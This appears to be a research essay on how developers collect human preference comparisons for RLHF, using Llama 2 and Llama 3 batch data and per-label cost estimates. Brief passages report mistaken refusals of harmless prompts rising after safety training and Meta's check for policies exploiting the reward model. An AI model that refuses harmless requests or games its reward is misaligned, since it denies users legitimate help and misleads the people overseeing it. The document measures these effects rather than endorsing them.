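Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave Anthropic no credit for disclosing raters' pay or the volume of its data. Anthropic told the assessors that its human-generated data comes from internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. The assessors knew about the instructions in the 2022 paper but gave no credit for those either, because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them.

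Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the text and the images in the training data. It gives total sizes for the text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and the images (more than a billion), but no separate figure for preference data. Anthropic also does not say how much of the preference data comes from people, which matters because in late 2022 it began using a model's judgments in place of human harmlessness labels, a method it called Constitutional AI.

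The summary mentions sources of fresh human judgments that the 2022 project didn't have. Anthropic may train on conversations in which users report feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, and on data from its own employees' use of unreleased models. A thumbs-down rates one response rather than comparing two, but the model it rates is in use at the time. Some of the training data dates from July 2026, the month of the model's release, though the company doesn't say whether any of that is preference data. These documents don't show whether Anthropic still collects comparisons every week.

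## Meta's rounds for Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta also collected labels weekly for the chat version of Llama 2. Its raters made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, compared with about 22,000 online comparisons in five weeks for Anthropic. Meta's last batch alone was about 50% larger than Anthropic's entire set of 162,000 comparisons.

Many of Meta's researchers at first preferred supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers that people have written. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain why they stopped collecting handwritten examples after 27,540 and had raters compare responses instead. When they checked a set of 180 examples against responses from the model trained on such examples, the model's responses were often about as good. A model that imitates people also learns from their careless answers, and it can do no better than the best writers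 among them. Comparing answers is easier for raters, who can often recognize a better answer than they could write.

### The rating task

A rater wrote a prompt, read two responses and picked the better one according to written criteria. To make the responses differ more, Meta sampled them from two variants of the model at varying temperatures (a setting that controls how random the word choice is). The rater also graded the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues chose pairs over longer rankings mainly to get as many different prompts as possible. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine responses at a time, so they read far more for each prompt.

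Raters worked on helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer and marked whether the responses were safe. They also chose the safest response, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had picked the more harmful one. Meta trained two reward models, one for each task, because a single model had trouble learning both when to help and when to refuse.

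Anthropic threw out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Meta built the grade into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser) − m).

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences. In one version it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. If the reward model scores a "significantly better" response 3 points above the other, the loss is 0.69, the same as when it scores two nearly tied responses equally. Training therefore keeps widening the gap on pairs where raters had a clear favorite.

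The margins improved accuracy very little. The helpfulness reward model picked the raters' choice 62.5% of the time without margins, 62.9% with the margins above, and 63.0% with margins a third as large. The larger margins raised accuracy on clear preferences from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on near-ties. They also pushed scores toward extremes, which Touvron and colleagues flag as a possible problem for reinforcement learning.

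### Fourteen weekly batches

The batches contained helpfulness and safety comparisons together. Turns and response lengths are averages.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Turns per conversation | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 4.0 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 3.9 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 3.9 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 3.7 | 163 |
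| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 4.1 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 3.9 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 3.6 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 3.6 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 3.7 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 3.8 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 3.9 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 4.2 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 4.3 | 259 |

The weekly volume grew about 45-fold. The first seven batches contain only 20% of the labels, and the last three contain 45%. Touvron and colleagues say the volume grew because Meta kept adding raters and the raters worked faster as they got used to the task. They don't say how much each contributed.

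The number of comparisons understates how much the work grew, because the responses also got longer. Raters read about 320 tokens of new response text per comparison in the first week and about 520 in the last. The total response text to read each week rose about 73-fold. Touvron and colleagues say they deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations, which lengthened the examples. That explanation fits only the second half of the project, since the average number of turns fell from 4.4 to 3.6 before climbing back.

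Because the weekly batches grew, new labels didn't become a tiny part of the total. The fourteenth batch made up nearly 18% of all the labels, compared with the 7% it would have made up if the batches had been equal. The eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth each made up about the same share, within a percentage point, of the labels collected by the time they arrived. Anthropic's online labels made up about 14% of its mixture after five weeks of collecting them.

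### Five versions from fourteen batches

Meta trained five versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, so on average it collected nearly three batches per version. Touvron and colleagues do not say which batches went into which version. They wanted labels on the latest policy before each new round of training because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the policy changes. But if one version stayed in the rating interface for three weeks, the third week's labels were mostly similar to those from the first two. Weekly batches can therefore add few fresh labels unless the developer also changes the models that raters see.

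Within a round, Meta mostly trained with a variant of rejection sampling, a method Anthropic had used to show raters better responses. The 70-billion-parameter policy generated several responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one. Meta then trained the policy on the best responses as if people had written them, and trained its smaller chat models on them too.

In the later versions, Meta added proximal policy optimization on top. It ran 200 to 400 iterations, which took about 330 seconds each for the 70-billion-parameter model, or roughly 18 to 37 hours in total. That fits easily into a weekly schedule but not a daily one.

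Each new version started again from the base model, and the third, V3, lost skills. The researchers noticed from its output that it was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Until then, they had trained each version only on the best responses sampled from the previous one, so V3 had learned only from V2's responses. From then on, they added the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem and improved the model considerably, but they give no figures.

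The reward model's training data still included the old human labels when V3 got worse at rhyming. A reward model can score good rhymes highly, but it can only select from the responses it is given, so if V2 seldom rhymed well, few good rhymes would have reached V3. Regardless of how fresh labels affect the reward model, the policy may also need examples of its earlier good responses.

To check for such losses, Meta included both the new version and the previous one in the next batch. As at Anthropic, raters' choices also tested the new version, which Touvron and colleagues describe as a comparison "for free" on new prompts.

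Between these checks, Meta used its reward models to choose among candidate policies, which saved money and time, and used human evaluators for major versions. To guard against policies that exploited the reward model, the researchers also scored the candidates with a second, more general reward model trained on public comparisons. They saw no sign that the policies' scores were diverging from people's preferences, and they suggest that the repeated updates may be why. The second model was a limited check, because Meta's main reward models had also trained partly on public comparisons and could share its errors.

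Comparisons with ChatGPT also give some reason for caution. From V3 onward, Meta's reward models preferred Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT more than half the time. GPT-4, used as a more neutral judge, favored Meta's model by a smaller margin, though the latest version still won over 60% of the time. Human evaluators were the least favorable of the three, though the prompts were not the same. On about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the 70-billion-parameter model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5%, with 31.5% ties, so Meta's model won only about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner.

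### Public datasets at the start and the finish

Meta had no preference labels of its own at the start, so it trained its first reward models on about 1.5 million public comparisons. Over a million were from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the rest included Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

Meta kept the public labels after its own arrived, even though the reward model needed to score only Llama 2-Chat's responses. Experiments showed no harm from keeping them, and Touvron and colleagues hoped that the extra variety would make it harder for the policy to find weaknesses in the reward model. Meta trained the final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness labels plus samples of its safety labels and the public ones. It trained the safety reward model on its safety labels and Anthropic's harmlessness labels, with 10% helpfulness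 data mixed in. The helpfulness data was particularly useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

However, public labels were no substitute for Meta's own. Two publicly available reward models picked the preferred response in only 52.8% and 53.8% of Meta's helpfulness test comparisons, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 picked it in 58.6% and Meta's own reward model in 63.2%. These results don't isolate the value of fresh labels, because the public reward models were also much smaller and were trained on labels from different people following different instructions.

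### More near-ties, harder prompts

Over the 14 batches, the share of comparisons that raters graded "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better policies, which more often produced two equally good responses for raters to compare.

That is probably a large part of it, but other things changed at the same time. Meta asked raters for fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, to teach the model new skills. When the researchers used a reward model to score responses to each batch's prompts, the scores fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the prompts got harder. Hard prompts can produce two good answers that raters can't tell apart, or two mediocre ones. Responses also got longer, and the many new raters may have been less confident. If Meta had given some of the early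 response pairs to the later raters, it could have measured how much of the change came from the raters.

Reward models can learn little from near-ties, as their accuracy on each grade of preference shows. The table gives the share of test comparisons in which each reward model picked the same response as the rater.

| Rater's grade | Helpfulness reward model, helpfulness tests | Safety reward model, safety tests |
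|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All grades | 63.2% | 64.5% |

In the lowest grade, both models did little better than guessing. People also agreed less on similar responses than on distinct ones. Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on the distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy, and by that reasoning a low average is not a serious concern. Meta's 63% is not comparable to the 67% that Anthropic's reward model scored on online labels, because Anthropic had removed its weakest preferences.

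The rise in near-ties makes a batch less useful for its size. If near-ties go from 20% to 50% of a batch, for example, raters have to read 1.6 times as many comparisons to produce the same number of clear preferences.

### Whether more labels still helped

Touvron and colleagues refitted reward models of several sizes as the weekly data accumulated. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of labels, and it had not levelled off by the end of the project. They took this as a sign that more labeling would improve accuracy further. They also argue that, other things equal, a better reward model directly improves the policy.

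Accuracy that has not levelled off may still be rising very slowly. Under the formula that Anthropic's researchers fitted to their own labels, accuracy never levels off, however small the gains become. By that formula, Meta's last three batches, with 641,530 comparisons, would have added only about 0.9 percentage points. The true gain may have been larger, because Meta's raters and models were different.

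The curve also doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of fresher ones. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, so each new week of labels gave the reward model both more training data and its first data resembling that week's test comparisons. Either could have raised the average. Holding out the same number from each batch also gives the early weeks more weight in the average, since the last three batches supplied 45% of the labels but only 21% of the test comparisons. Those last batches had the longest responses and probably the most near-ties, so the reported averages probably overstate how well the reward models judged the newest policies.

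A more telling test is to fit a reward model each time a batch arrives and test it on batches it has not seen. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on repeatedly improving chat models in production, did this with two kinds of chat comparisons. On later batches, its reward models were about 55% to 60% accurate for one kind and 50% to 55% for the other. Accuracy on a batch improved once the training data included it, reaching 74% and 67% for the late December 2024 batch. New batches did little for accuracy on old ones, and the paper concludes that each batch held fairly distinct preferences. Batches can differ in their prompts, raters and instructions as well as in the policy that wrote the responses, so the improvement is not all due to freshness. Still, it suggests that some of Meta's rising curve came from training on each new batch and would not have appeared if Meta had bought 1.4 million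 labels in the first month.

Extra labels also helped more in some areas than in others. In one experiment, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six models with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. Average safety scores from Meta's own reward models rose sharply, while average helpfulness scores stayed level, which the researchers attributed to already having plenty of helpfulness data. The added safety data also caused more mistaken refusals, which these averages did not show. On 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet, the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 15% to 27%.

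### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and its largest model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with new comparisons and new supervised examples collected in each. In each round, Meta first trained a reward model. The latest policy then wrote 10 to 30 responses to each of the raters' prompts, and Meta fine-tuned on the responses the reward model scored highest, together with other data. Finally, Meta applied direct preference optimization (DPO). Meta also tried proximal policy optimization, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions.

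Llama 3's rating task was close to Llama 2's. After each round, Meta put several models trained on different data and with different recipes into the interface, and each prompt got responses from two of them. Raters again graded the strength of their preference on four levels, with "marginally better" as the lowest. Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved and focused them on areas where it lagged.

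The main addition was an editing step, in which a rater could improve the winning response by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore came with three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected, from best to worst. Anthropic had collected some edited responses too, but Meta made editing a regular part of the task. Editing seems a sensible way to handle near-ties, because a rater who improves one of two equally good responses creates a difference that the reward model can learn from.

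For Llama 3, Meta trained both the reward model and the policy only on comparisons graded "significantly better" or "better", discarding the near-ties in the two lower grades. If near-ties were as common as in the last Llama 2 batches, this would have removed a large share of the labels, but Meta doesn't give a figure. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had found that removing low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate, but they had under 65,000 labels, and Meta could presumably spare far more. Meta also removed the margin from the loss because its benefit shrank as the data grew, and with only two grades left there were fewer distinctions for it to capture.

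In each round, Meta fitted the reward model on all the available preference data except the near-ties. It ran DPO mainly on the most recent batches, because those comparisons are closer to what the current policy writes. This makes sense because the reward model needs the old labels for their examples of bad answers, as Anthropic's did, whereas DPO makes the losing responses less probable, which changes little for users if the policy would no longer write them. Meta reports no comparison with DPO on all the labels, so how much the fresh ones added is unknown.

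The paper breaks the comparisons down by type:

| Type | Share of comparisons | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response | Tokens per example | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 36 | 271 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 114 | 463 | 1,621 | 3.2 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 77 | 421 | 1,299 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 47 | 130 | 708 | 1.6 |
| All | 100% | 45 | 284 | 1,042 | 3.8 |

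An example here is one response together with its prompt and the earlier conversation. Meta notes that Llama 3's prompts and responses were longer than Llama 2's and takes this as a sign of more complex tasks. The examples were 30% longer than the average for the whole Llama 2 project but only 3% longer than those in Llama 2's last batch, so most of the increase happened before Llama 3 began. The general English examples were about as long as those in that last batch. The clearer change is in the other three types, where coding prompts, for instance, were about three times as long as general English ones.

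### Expert models for code and other languages

Raters can't give useful comparisons if both responses are bad, which was a risk where the general model was still weak. For code, Meta took a copy of the model partway through pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text) and kept training it on a trillion tokens that were over 85% code. It then aligned this "code expert" much as it did the main model, and used it to collect human labels on code in the later rounds. It made a multilingual expert the same way, with 90% of the extra data in languages other than English.

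Meta also used the multilingual expert model to collect labels until the main model had finished pre-training, so raters could start without waiting for it.

Such labels are only partly fresh by the usual definition, because the expert wrote the responses and the policy being trained may write rather different ones. Meta evidently preferred labels on good code from a closely related model to labels on poor code from the policy itself. The aims of fresh labels and good code conflict less as the policy catches up with the expert.

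For a version of Llama 3 it was developing to read images, Meta was more explicit about when a label is too old. It drew responses from a pool of its best recent models, updated weekly. For DPO it kept only recent batches and dropped any that differed too much from the current policy's output, for example because the underlying pre-trained model had changed. Raters could edit the winning response to correct mistakes, because image tasks require high accuracy. Meta kept this step optional because editing improves quality but reduces the number of labels. In human evaluations, the model after DPO beat the supervised model it started from in every round. This supports training on the comparisons but doesn't isolate the effect of their freshness, and Meta had also added synthetic comparisons to the human ones.

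### What Meta stopped publishing

For Llama 2, Meta published the size of every weekly batch and the reward model's accuracy on each grade of preference. For Llama 3, it published percentages instead of counts, with no total or batch-by-batch breakdown. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, gives about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but only general statements for Llama 3, such as Meta's claim to have improved both the quantity and the quality of its data. From what Meta published, readers can't tell whether Llama 3's six rounds used more labels than Llama 2's 14 batches, or how many judgments Meta discarded as near-ties.

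Llama 3's supervised training data was mostly model-generated, and human comparisons were one input among several. For code, Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples because they were cheaper than intensive human annotation and did not depend on raters' expertise. Raters still supplied the comparisons for training the reward model, which Meta used to select many of the responses that the policy trained on.

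Less published information is available for Llama 4, from 2025. *Decoding Alignment* calls the model card vague about how Meta filtered its data. The line it quotes describes classifiers, built on language models, that select "high-quality prompts and responses", and does not mention raters, comparisons or rounds.

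## The time and price of one comparison

Touvron and colleagues list the size of every Llama 2 batch but not what Meta paid for them, and few developers publish prices. Anyone can still estimate the price of a comparison from its parts:

price = (minutes / 60) × hourly pay × raters per item × (1 + overhead).

The total time for one comparison includes reading the conversation and both responses and deciding between them. In Anthropic's and Meta's tasks, it also includes writing the message that the model answers.

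Hourly pay depends heavily on where raters live and what they know. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on safety training, reports average contract pay of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour for its raters, about two to two and a half times the local average. Anthropic paid $20 an hour to the raters it hired through Upwork for red-teaming. A minute of work can therefore cost more than twice as much in one project as in another, even when both pay well by local standards.

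Some developers have several raters judge each pair and take the majority's choice. *HRLAIF* (2024), a paper on AI feedback, reports that human labels cost ¥6.3 per pair with three raters, or ¥2.1 (roughly $0.30) per rater. Dividing by three assumes that every rater does the whole task. If one rater writes the prompt and two others only judge the responses, only the judging time triples.

Overhead is what the developer pays per label on top of raters' wages, such as a platform's fee or a vendor's margin. The rating software and the engineers who maintain it cost about the same for 1,000 labels as for 100,000, so they don't belong in the price per label.

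### Two worked examples

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, published a full breakdown of their labeling costs. They hired German speakers through Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, to judge whether 5,000 TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. This takes much less work than comparing chat responses, because the comments came from a collection with a median length of 14 words and raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each.

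Six raters worked a total of 26 hours at £9 an hour, or £234. Prolific's 33% fee added £77.92, bringing the total to about $416. The wages cover only these six people's hours, so the total seems to leave out two others whom the researchers recruited and dropped after a qualification test.

All six raters judged the first 250 comments, three judged each of the next 950, and one judged each of the remaining 3,800. That makes 8,150 judgments, or 1.63 per comment, at about 11.5 seconds (0.19 minutes) each. The formula gives

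(0.19 / 60) × £9 × 1.63 × 1.33 ≈ £0.062, or $0.083 per comment.

Hakimi and colleagues apply this average to every comment, which gives a cost of $316 for the 3,800 comments they used for training. But these were the comments that only one person judged, so at the hourly rate and pace of the main round they cost about $165. When the number of raters varies, an average price per item can be far from the actual cost for part of a dataset.

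A chat comparison needs far more reading. Weighted by the size of each batch, Llama 2's comparisons had about 470 tokens of new response text, or roughly 350 words. At 240 words a minute, a reasonable reading speed for an adult, that takes a minute and a half. Suppose the rater needs as long again to write a message, weigh the answers and record a choice. At $15 an hour, with one rater and the same 33% overhead, the price is

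(3 / 60) × $15 × 1 × 1.33 ≈ $1.00.

One comparison would cost $0.33 if a single rater skimmed both answers in one minute, and $3 if three careful raters each did the whole task.

### Where the $1.30 estimate comes from

Researchers who need a price for human labels often have to use one from another project. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what the same budget buys in human and AI-generated preference data. It prices one human example at $1.30, a figure based on the cost of Anthropic's red-teaming.

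Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) put the cost of the crowdworkers alone at at least $60,000 in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Banerjee and colleagues divided this by the roughly 39,000 examples reported in that paper, which gives about $1.55 per example, and by the roughly 45,000 in the released dataset, which gives a little over $1.30. They chose the lower figure to be conservative. They call it a replication cost, meaning what someone would plausibly pay to commission data of this kind and scale today. It covers only raters' labor and is not an estimate of what any particular dataset cost.

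The $1.55 figure is the price of a conversation rather than a single comparison, because the 38,961 examples in the red-teaming paper are conversations. Raters made one comparison per turn, and most conversations had one to four turns, so a typical conversation produced more than one comparison. Anthropic's pay rates confirm that the price is per conversation. Raters on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each.

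Bai and colleagues count 42,000 red-teaming comparisons of responses from their context-distilled model. Ganguli and colleagues report 17,739 conversations with what appears to be the same model. If all the comparisons came from those conversations, each conversation produced about 2.4 comparisons, and each comparison cost about $0.65.

Banerjee and colleagues' figure of 45,000 is also close to Bai and colleagues' total of 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, and the two may count the same thing. If so, the $1.30 estimate divides the cost of all 39,000 conversations by a number of comparisons that came mostly from fewer than half of them.

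According to the same records, raters could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, which is at most six minutes per conversation. Each conversation had an average of 2.4 comparisons, so a comparison took roughly two and a half minutes at most. That time includes writing their own messages and, before each conversation, describing how they planned to attack the model.

Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions also hold at other prices, from $1.00 to $1.60. The conversion suggests $0.65, which is below that range. Halving the price of human labels would probably not overturn their main result, though, since AI-generated examples cost them only one or two cents each. The paper also uses one price for every dataset, which is a bigger concern. Examples average 1,052 tokens in one of its helpfulness datasets and 356 in its summarization dataset. If raters' time depends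 mostly on reading, the longer examples should cost about three times as much.

### A price per word and a market price

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, arrives at $0.67 per comparison by a different route. Google Cloud's human annotation service charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of text for classification tasks, with 50 words to a unit. The average is about $0.11 per 50 words. A rater comparing two summaries of a Reddit post has to read the post and both summaries, 304 words in total, and

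304 × $0.11 / 50 ≈ $0.67.

This is the price a customer would pay, so it includes the vendor's overhead as well as the raters' wages. Reading takes 76 seconds at 240 words a minute. The service would charge about $32 per hour of reading, enough to cover a $15 wage and leave a margin. The estimate excludes the cost of training raters and any extra pay for expertise. The labels in the experiments came from existing datasets, so nobody paid this price for them.

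The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of one human preference, as of 2026, at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. It gives no derivation for these figures.

| Source | Price | Unit | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | $0.05 | One judgment of a short comment | Wages and platform fee |
| *HRLAIF* | About $0.30 | One rater's judgment of a pair | A third of the price of a pair with three raters |
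| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | One pair of summaries | List price of a labeling service |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | One example | Labor, derived from the red-teaming bill |
| Ganguli and colleagues | About $1.55 | One conversation, often with several comparisons | Labor, including writing the messages |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | $1 to over $10 | One preference, or one prompt | General estimate for 2026 |

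### Why prices differ by more than ten times

The parts of the formula multiply, so moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in cost. A project that takes twice as long per comparison, pays twice the wage, uses two raters instead of one and has 100% overhead instead of none will pay 16 times as much for each item.

The figures vary partly because they count different things. Some cover only labor and omit the margin that a developer pays when it buys labels through a vendor. Others are prices per prompt or per conversation, which look higher than prices per comparison because they can cover several comparisons. If a rater makes four choices in a conversation that costs $4, each comparison costs $1.

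The time a comparison takes also depends on the task. Raters in a chat project have to think of something to ask, while raters working from Reddit posts start with existing text. Later turns take longer to judge if the rater has to reread the conversation, though someone who has just written half of it may not need to. Llama 3's coding responses were about 70% longer than its general English ones, so a coding comparison takes more reading, even before anyone checks whether the code works.

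Checking responses can take longer than reading them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict protocol for people verifying preference labels. Raters had to use a search engine for factual questions, and for code they had to have a language model run it and check the result. They could also consult other models, but the final judgment had to be their own. A label made this way is probably worth more than a quick impression, but it can easily take several times as long.

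Comparisons that need an expert take longer and require a higher wage. If a specialist earns $80 an hour and takes 15 minutes to compare two answers to a hard question, the comparison costs $20 before overhead. These numbers are illustrative, because good first-hand prices for expert comparisons are hard to find. The textbook calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Its figure of over $10 per prompt is at least consistent with paying for longer or more skilled work.

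The contract price also differs from the price of each label the developer uses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical smaller contract with a labeling vendor as lasting about six weeks and costing around $500,000. Vendors often discount the first batches to win customers, so a pilot can make later labels look cheaper than they will be. Developers also tend to discard more of the early data because of quality problems. At an assumed $5 per comparison, $500,000 buys 100,000 comparisons. If the developer discards 30% of them, each remaining comparison costs about $7.14.

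Even labels that pass the checks may not improve the model. In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, from his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes a first attempt to collect labels at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The team wasn't prepared enough to get meaningful gains from its labels, and in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models it wasn't confident in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never goes into a final model.

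### What Llama 2's comparisons may have cost

The published unit prices give a rough idea of what it would cost to replicate Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons:

- At $0.67 each, they would cost about $0.95 million.
- At $1.30 each, they would cost about $1.84 million.

The lower figure uses a service's list price for short summaries, but Llama 2's comparisons were longer. Two average Llama 2 responses together have about 350 words, so at the same rate per word one comparison would cost $0.77 and the whole project $1.09 million. At the worked example's $1.00 per comparison, the project would cost $1.42 million. All these estimates assume one rater per comparison and ordinary crowdwork, and they leave out staff, software and computing.

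Estimates of what Meta spent are higher. In his first post on Llama 2, Lambert estimated that the preference data cost about $25 million if Meta paid market rates. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he lowered his estimate to about $8 million because he had overlooked that each prompt had about four turns. Treating the price of a red-teaming conversation as the price of a comparison is the same kind of mistake. Lambert estimated that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20 million to $45 million, so $8 million of preference data would be 18% to 40% of the total.

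Eight million dollars works out at $5.64 per comparison. With one rater, a $15 wage and 33% overhead, the formula gives that price only if each comparison takes 17 minutes. If a comparison takes three minutes, the wage would have to be about $85 an hour. Neither seems likely for ordinary chat, but better-paid raters, longer tasks and a large vendor margin could together bring the price to that level. Meta's shift to more complex prompts would also have added time.

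A later Interconnects post suggests that Meta probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for a single final model, not counting experiments and evaluation. The estimate is based on the Llama 2 numbers and on rumors. These figures and the textbook's prices all come from Lambert, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. He has bought this kind of data, so his sense of market prices is useful, but none of the estimates comes from Meta's accounts. The replication estimates are easier to check, though they are probably too low for a company that buys from vendors in a hurry.

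### Preference labels and the wider market for human data

People sometimes cite figures for the whole data-labeling industry, which are much larger, as evidence of what RLHF costs. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenue of major labeling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported computing cost of the final training runs of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

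The two totals don't cover the same activity. The labeling companies' revenue comes from all their customers and includes work for models that were never released to the public. The computing total covers one successful run for each of six models, none of them from Google. As Zhu and Kang acknowledge, it leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centers. These differences push the ratio up. Zhu and Kang also leave out developers' spending on their own employees and on smaller vendors, which pushes the ratio down, but probably not by enough to cancel the other errors.

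Their estimate of growth is weaker still. They report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. But Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Even if the total for 2024 was $2 billion, 88-fold growth would mean a total of only $23 million in 2023, which is hard to believe. The 88 is more likely an average of the companies' separate growth rates. Zhu and Kang say that most of the reported growth comes from Mercor, whose annual revenue reportedly rose very quickly from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

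Zhu and Kang also give examples of two individual models, assuming a price of $100 per human-labeled item. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning. At $100 each, those examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price.

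A price of $100 may be fair for a hard problem with a verified answer that an expert has to write, but it is far above any published estimate for a chat comparison. At $1.30 each, 140,000 comparisons would cost $182,000, well under MiniMax-M1's computing cost. Whether human data costs more than computing depends largely on what kind of data the developer buys.

In another Interconnects post, Lambert divides the human data that language-model developers buy into instructions, preferences and evaluations. Instructions are example answers for a model to imitate. He argues that the market for them was already shrinking by the time of Llama 3.1, because the best models write more reliably than people on all but the most specialized topics, but he still saw a need for human preferences and evaluations. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training work on Llama, said he would spend his whole data budget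 on preferences and RLHF rather than on instructions. The more recent textbook also lists prompts and difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do as priorities for human data.

The market has grown since Zhu and Kang's comparison. SemiAnalysis' *the future of meta superintelligence* reports that Mercor, Surge and Handshake each have more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (current sales projected over a full year). This revenue comes from human data and from reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a program can often check whether the model succeeded. The figures don't show how much developers spend on preferences. At $10 each, the three companies' combined $3 billion would buy 300 million comparisons, more than 200 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. Most of the money therefore probably goes to other kinds of data, or to comparisons that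 cost far more than $10.

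## Staffing and scheduling a round

A developer that can afford a batch of comparisons also has to find enough raters who are free the week its model is ready for them. Raters who start too early have nothing useful to judge, and if they start too late, the policy may have changed by the time their labels arrive.

### The calendar

A round can easily take more than three weeks, even if no step takes longer than five days. The durations below are assumptions, in working days, for a team whose software already works.

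| Step | One step at a time | With overlap | How the developer saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy and serve it to raters | 1 | 1 | |
| Write or revise instructions | 2 | 0 | Does this while the policy is still training |
| Pilot the instructions with a few raters | 2 | 0 | Pilots them on the previous policy |
| Label | 5 | 5 | |
| Check the labels and deliver them | 2 | 1 | Checks each day's labels as they arrive |
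| Refit the reward model | 1 | 1 | |
| Train the new policy | 2 | 2 | |
| Evaluate the new policy | 2 | 0 | Does this during the next batch |
| Total | 17 | 10 | |

Freezing a policy means the developer stops training it, so that every response in the batch comes from the same version. Serving it means running it on machines fast enough for raters to get replies within seconds. The remaining ten days are hard to shorten because each step needs the output of the one before. More raters would shorten the labeling and more GPUs would shorten the training, but the last day of checking can't start until the last labels arrive.

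Piloting on the previous policy is risky because the new one may make mistakes that the instructions don't cover. A few raters could spend the first morning of the batch on the new policy's outputs to catch the worst of these mistakes.

The developer can also collect prompts early, if raters don't have to write them as they chat. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, because models tend to flatter the person they are talking to. Separating the two jobs makes long conversations impractical, though, since someone has to keep them going in real time. For the social chat characters described in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta had some raters chat with a character and judge its replies turn by turn, while others judged only the last response in a stored conversation. The second task needs no live model, so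 a developer can generate the responses beforehand.

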